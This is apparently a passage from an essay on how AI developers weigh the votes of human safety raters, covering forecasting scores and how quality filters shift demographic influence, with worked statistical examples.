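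In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan defends a larger say for competent people on instrumental grounds, meaning that he judges a political system by its results. He replies to Estlund that nobody has a right to impose incompetent decisions on others, without claiming that experts have a right to rule. Similarly, a defendant can object to a jury that ignored the evidence without claiming that some wiser person was entitled to a seat on it.

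Brennan's reply is persuasive when people can recognise a bad result. If a panel approves chatbot answers that recommend dangerous drug doses, the patients harmed won't care that the panel was representative. But showing that weighted votes give better results requires a standard for "better". Medicine supplies one for drug doses, but when the question is how far a chatbot should protect adults from their own choices, people disagree about the standard itself, and choosing one settles the question before anybody votes. The instrumental argument therefore supports testing raters on facts, but not giving some raters' priorities more weight than others'.

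Estlund's objection also has limits here, because users can often choose another chatbot, whereas citizens can't easily escape their country's laws. And a company that openly builds a product to its own taste isn't claiming to speak for the public. The objection is strongest when a company presents its raters' verdict as the public's decision.

### What developers can still score

Developers can score at least three things in value-laden work. The first is factual premises. The psychiatrists' ratings combined forecasts with priorities, and so does the judgment about the security question. That judgment depends partly on facts, such as whether the described steps work and whether public manuals already contain them. DICES-350 raters also answered some factual questions, such as whether a conversation contained demonstrably false theories.

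Scoring raters on these facts doesn't have to change how much anyone's vote counts. If R knows that the steps are in public manuals, the developer can check this and tell the other four before they vote. The panel then benefits from R's knowledge without giving R extra influence over how cautious the AI should be.

Raters can also forecast what a population would say, and the developer can check their forecasts with a survey. If a rater predicts that a share q of adults would find a response harmful, and the survey finds a share s, the developer can use the squared error (q − s)² as a score. Like the Brier score, it rewards raters for reporting what they actually expect.

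In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful others would find them, but did not score the second set of answers as forecasts. Groups differed less on the second question. The probability that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man was 0.55 on the first question and 0.52 on the second. The corresponding probability for Black and White raters fell from 0.57 to 0.53.

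Raters may therefore agree more about public opinion than in their own opinions, but agreement doesn't make them right. On average, they thought others would find the images more harmful than they themselves did. If they took "others" to mean people like those in the pool, they overestimated other people's concern, because the two averages should have been about equal. They may instead have been thinking of the people an image targets. A developer who wants to score such forecasts should specify whose opinions raters are predicting.

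Finally, raters can forecast their own later view. A developer could ask a rater which of two answers they prefer and how likely they are to choose the same one next week. A rater who repeats their choice 86% of the time has an expected Brier loss of 0.12 if they say 86%, and 0.14 if they say 100%. Asking for this forecast would let raters say when they are torn, and the developer could give an unsettled preference less influence without lowering the rater's weight on everything else.

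Raters could get a perfect score on these forecasts by remembering and repeating their first answers, so the repeats need to be hard to recognise. A later view is also not always better. Many of the kidney study's participants relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or may have been tired. It would be better to have raters forecast what they would think after reading good arguments on both sides, but whoever picks the arguments would then have some control over the result.

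### Predicting opinion and shaping it

A rater who is good at forecasting public opinion should get more weight when the developer estimates public opinion. But that skill is no reason to give the rater's own opinion more weight, just as a pollster who predicts every election correctly still gets only one vote. A rater may even disagree with the majority they forecast, for example by correctly predicting that 80% of people will call a joke offensive while thinking that those people are wrong.

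Using forecasting scores to weight preferences would also favour people with conventional views. Suppose 70% of people hold one view, and every rater assumes that everyone agrees with them. Raters in the majority predict 100% support for their view and have a squared error of 0.09. Raters in the minority predict 0% support for the majority's view and have a squared error of 0.49. Neither group knows anything about other people, but the majority looks more skilled. Weighting by those scores would give the majority extra influence on top of its numbers, much as in the example of seven raters against three, where a method based on agreement counted a difference in taste as incompetence.

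Developers can avoid this by asking raters both questions and keeping the answers separate. They can weight the forecasts by each rater's past accuracy to estimate what people think, and count the votes equally to decide what the panel wants. Raters with an agenda might still distort either answer, and although a later survey can expose a false forecast, there is no comparable check on whether raters reported their real preferences.

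### How tests shift influence between groups

Even a sensible quality check can change who has a say. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 DICES-350 raters, including some who had worked suspiciously fast.

| Group | Before | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 57 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 47 | 23% |
| Asian | 26 | 21 | 19% |
| Black | 29 | 23 | 21% |
| Latine | 22 | 22 | 0% |
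| Multiracial | 16 | 13 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 25 | 17% |

A difference this large between men and women would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, although it is the most striking of several comparisons on a small sample. It doesn't show that the check was unfair, since labels from people who didn't read the conversations are worthless whoever gave them. But the check reduced men's share of the votes from 50% to 45%. Aroyo and colleagues could restore the balance by recruiting more men, or by weighting each remaining man's vote by 1.10 and each remaining woman's by 0.92.

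Tests against experts' labels raise a harder problem, because experts may apply a stricter standard than the crowd. In the same dataset, the crowd's majority disagreed with the trust-and-safety experts on 34% of conversations. On 30% only the experts said "unsafe", and on 4% only the crowd did. A rater who always sided with the crowd would match the experts on 66% of conversations, below the 75% agreement that OpenAI looked for when it hired raters for InstructGPT. The experts write the guidelines and may notice violations that others overlook, but a test against their labels would still favour raters who share their stricter standard, whether or not those raters know more.

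Credentials can also shift results. In PluriHarms, more educated, male or more liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, while people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. A developer who required a degree would probably get somewhat more permissive ratings. The effect would be small on average, because all the measured traits together explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits.

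*The Consensus Trap*, a 2026 survey of research on data labelling, goes further and argues that majority votes and agreement scores silence minorities and usually favour a Western, White and male perspective. But whose view wins depends on who is in the pool, and high agreement can also mean that a question was easy. The argument is more convincing for groups with a distinctive shared view. In the image study, young Black raters agreed with each other about 39% more than they agreed with everyone else, on a measure corrected for chance. They made up only about a fifteenth of the pool, so scoring raters by their agreement with the whole pool would give them hardly any credit for the views they shared with each other.

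Some researchers would give such groups more weight on purpose. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) describes a model that predicts how different groups would label a text and lets the developer set each group's weight. One option gives more weight to members of the group the text targets, because they often have the best basis for judging harm. In Coyne's terms, this treats them as better evidence, which makes most sense for questions such as whether a phrase is a known slur. The other options are equal weights for all groups, weights that follow a policy, and weights based on expertise. A developer who runs all four can see which verdicts depend on the weighting.

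A filter can change the mix of opinions without changing the mix of groups, so checking demographic balance isn't enough. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' traits hardly predicted their inconsistency ratios, yet the filter removed the more permissive raters. Their data don't rule out an effect on groups either. With other traits equal, women's ratios were 0.044 higher than men's, about half the typical spread between raters. The true difference could be zero, but if the estimate is right, a cut at the median would remove about 60% of the women and 40% of the men.

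To combine a knowledge test with fair representation, Brennan suggests weighting votes by knowledge while correcting statistically for race, income and sex. Suppose two groups, G and H, each make up half of the population, and everyone takes a quiz on the facts before judging an AI's answer.

| | Group G | Group H |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the quiz | 20% | 60% |
| Call the answer harmful, among those who pass | 40% | 60% |
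| Call the answer harmful, among those who fail | 70% | 80% |

With equal votes, 66% of people call the answer harmful. If only those who pass can vote, the figure falls to 55%, but G's share of the votes also falls from 50% to 25%. If the developer then weights the votes so that each group again counts for half, the figure is 50%.

The last figure estimates what the population would say if everyone knew the facts, but only if people who pass vote differently because of what they know. The fifth of G who pass may also be richer or better educated than the rest, and may want different things from an AI. A developer can test this by explaining the facts to a random half of those who failed, then asking both halves to vote again. If the informed half moves further towards the views of those who passed than the other half does, knowledge explains at least part of the difference.
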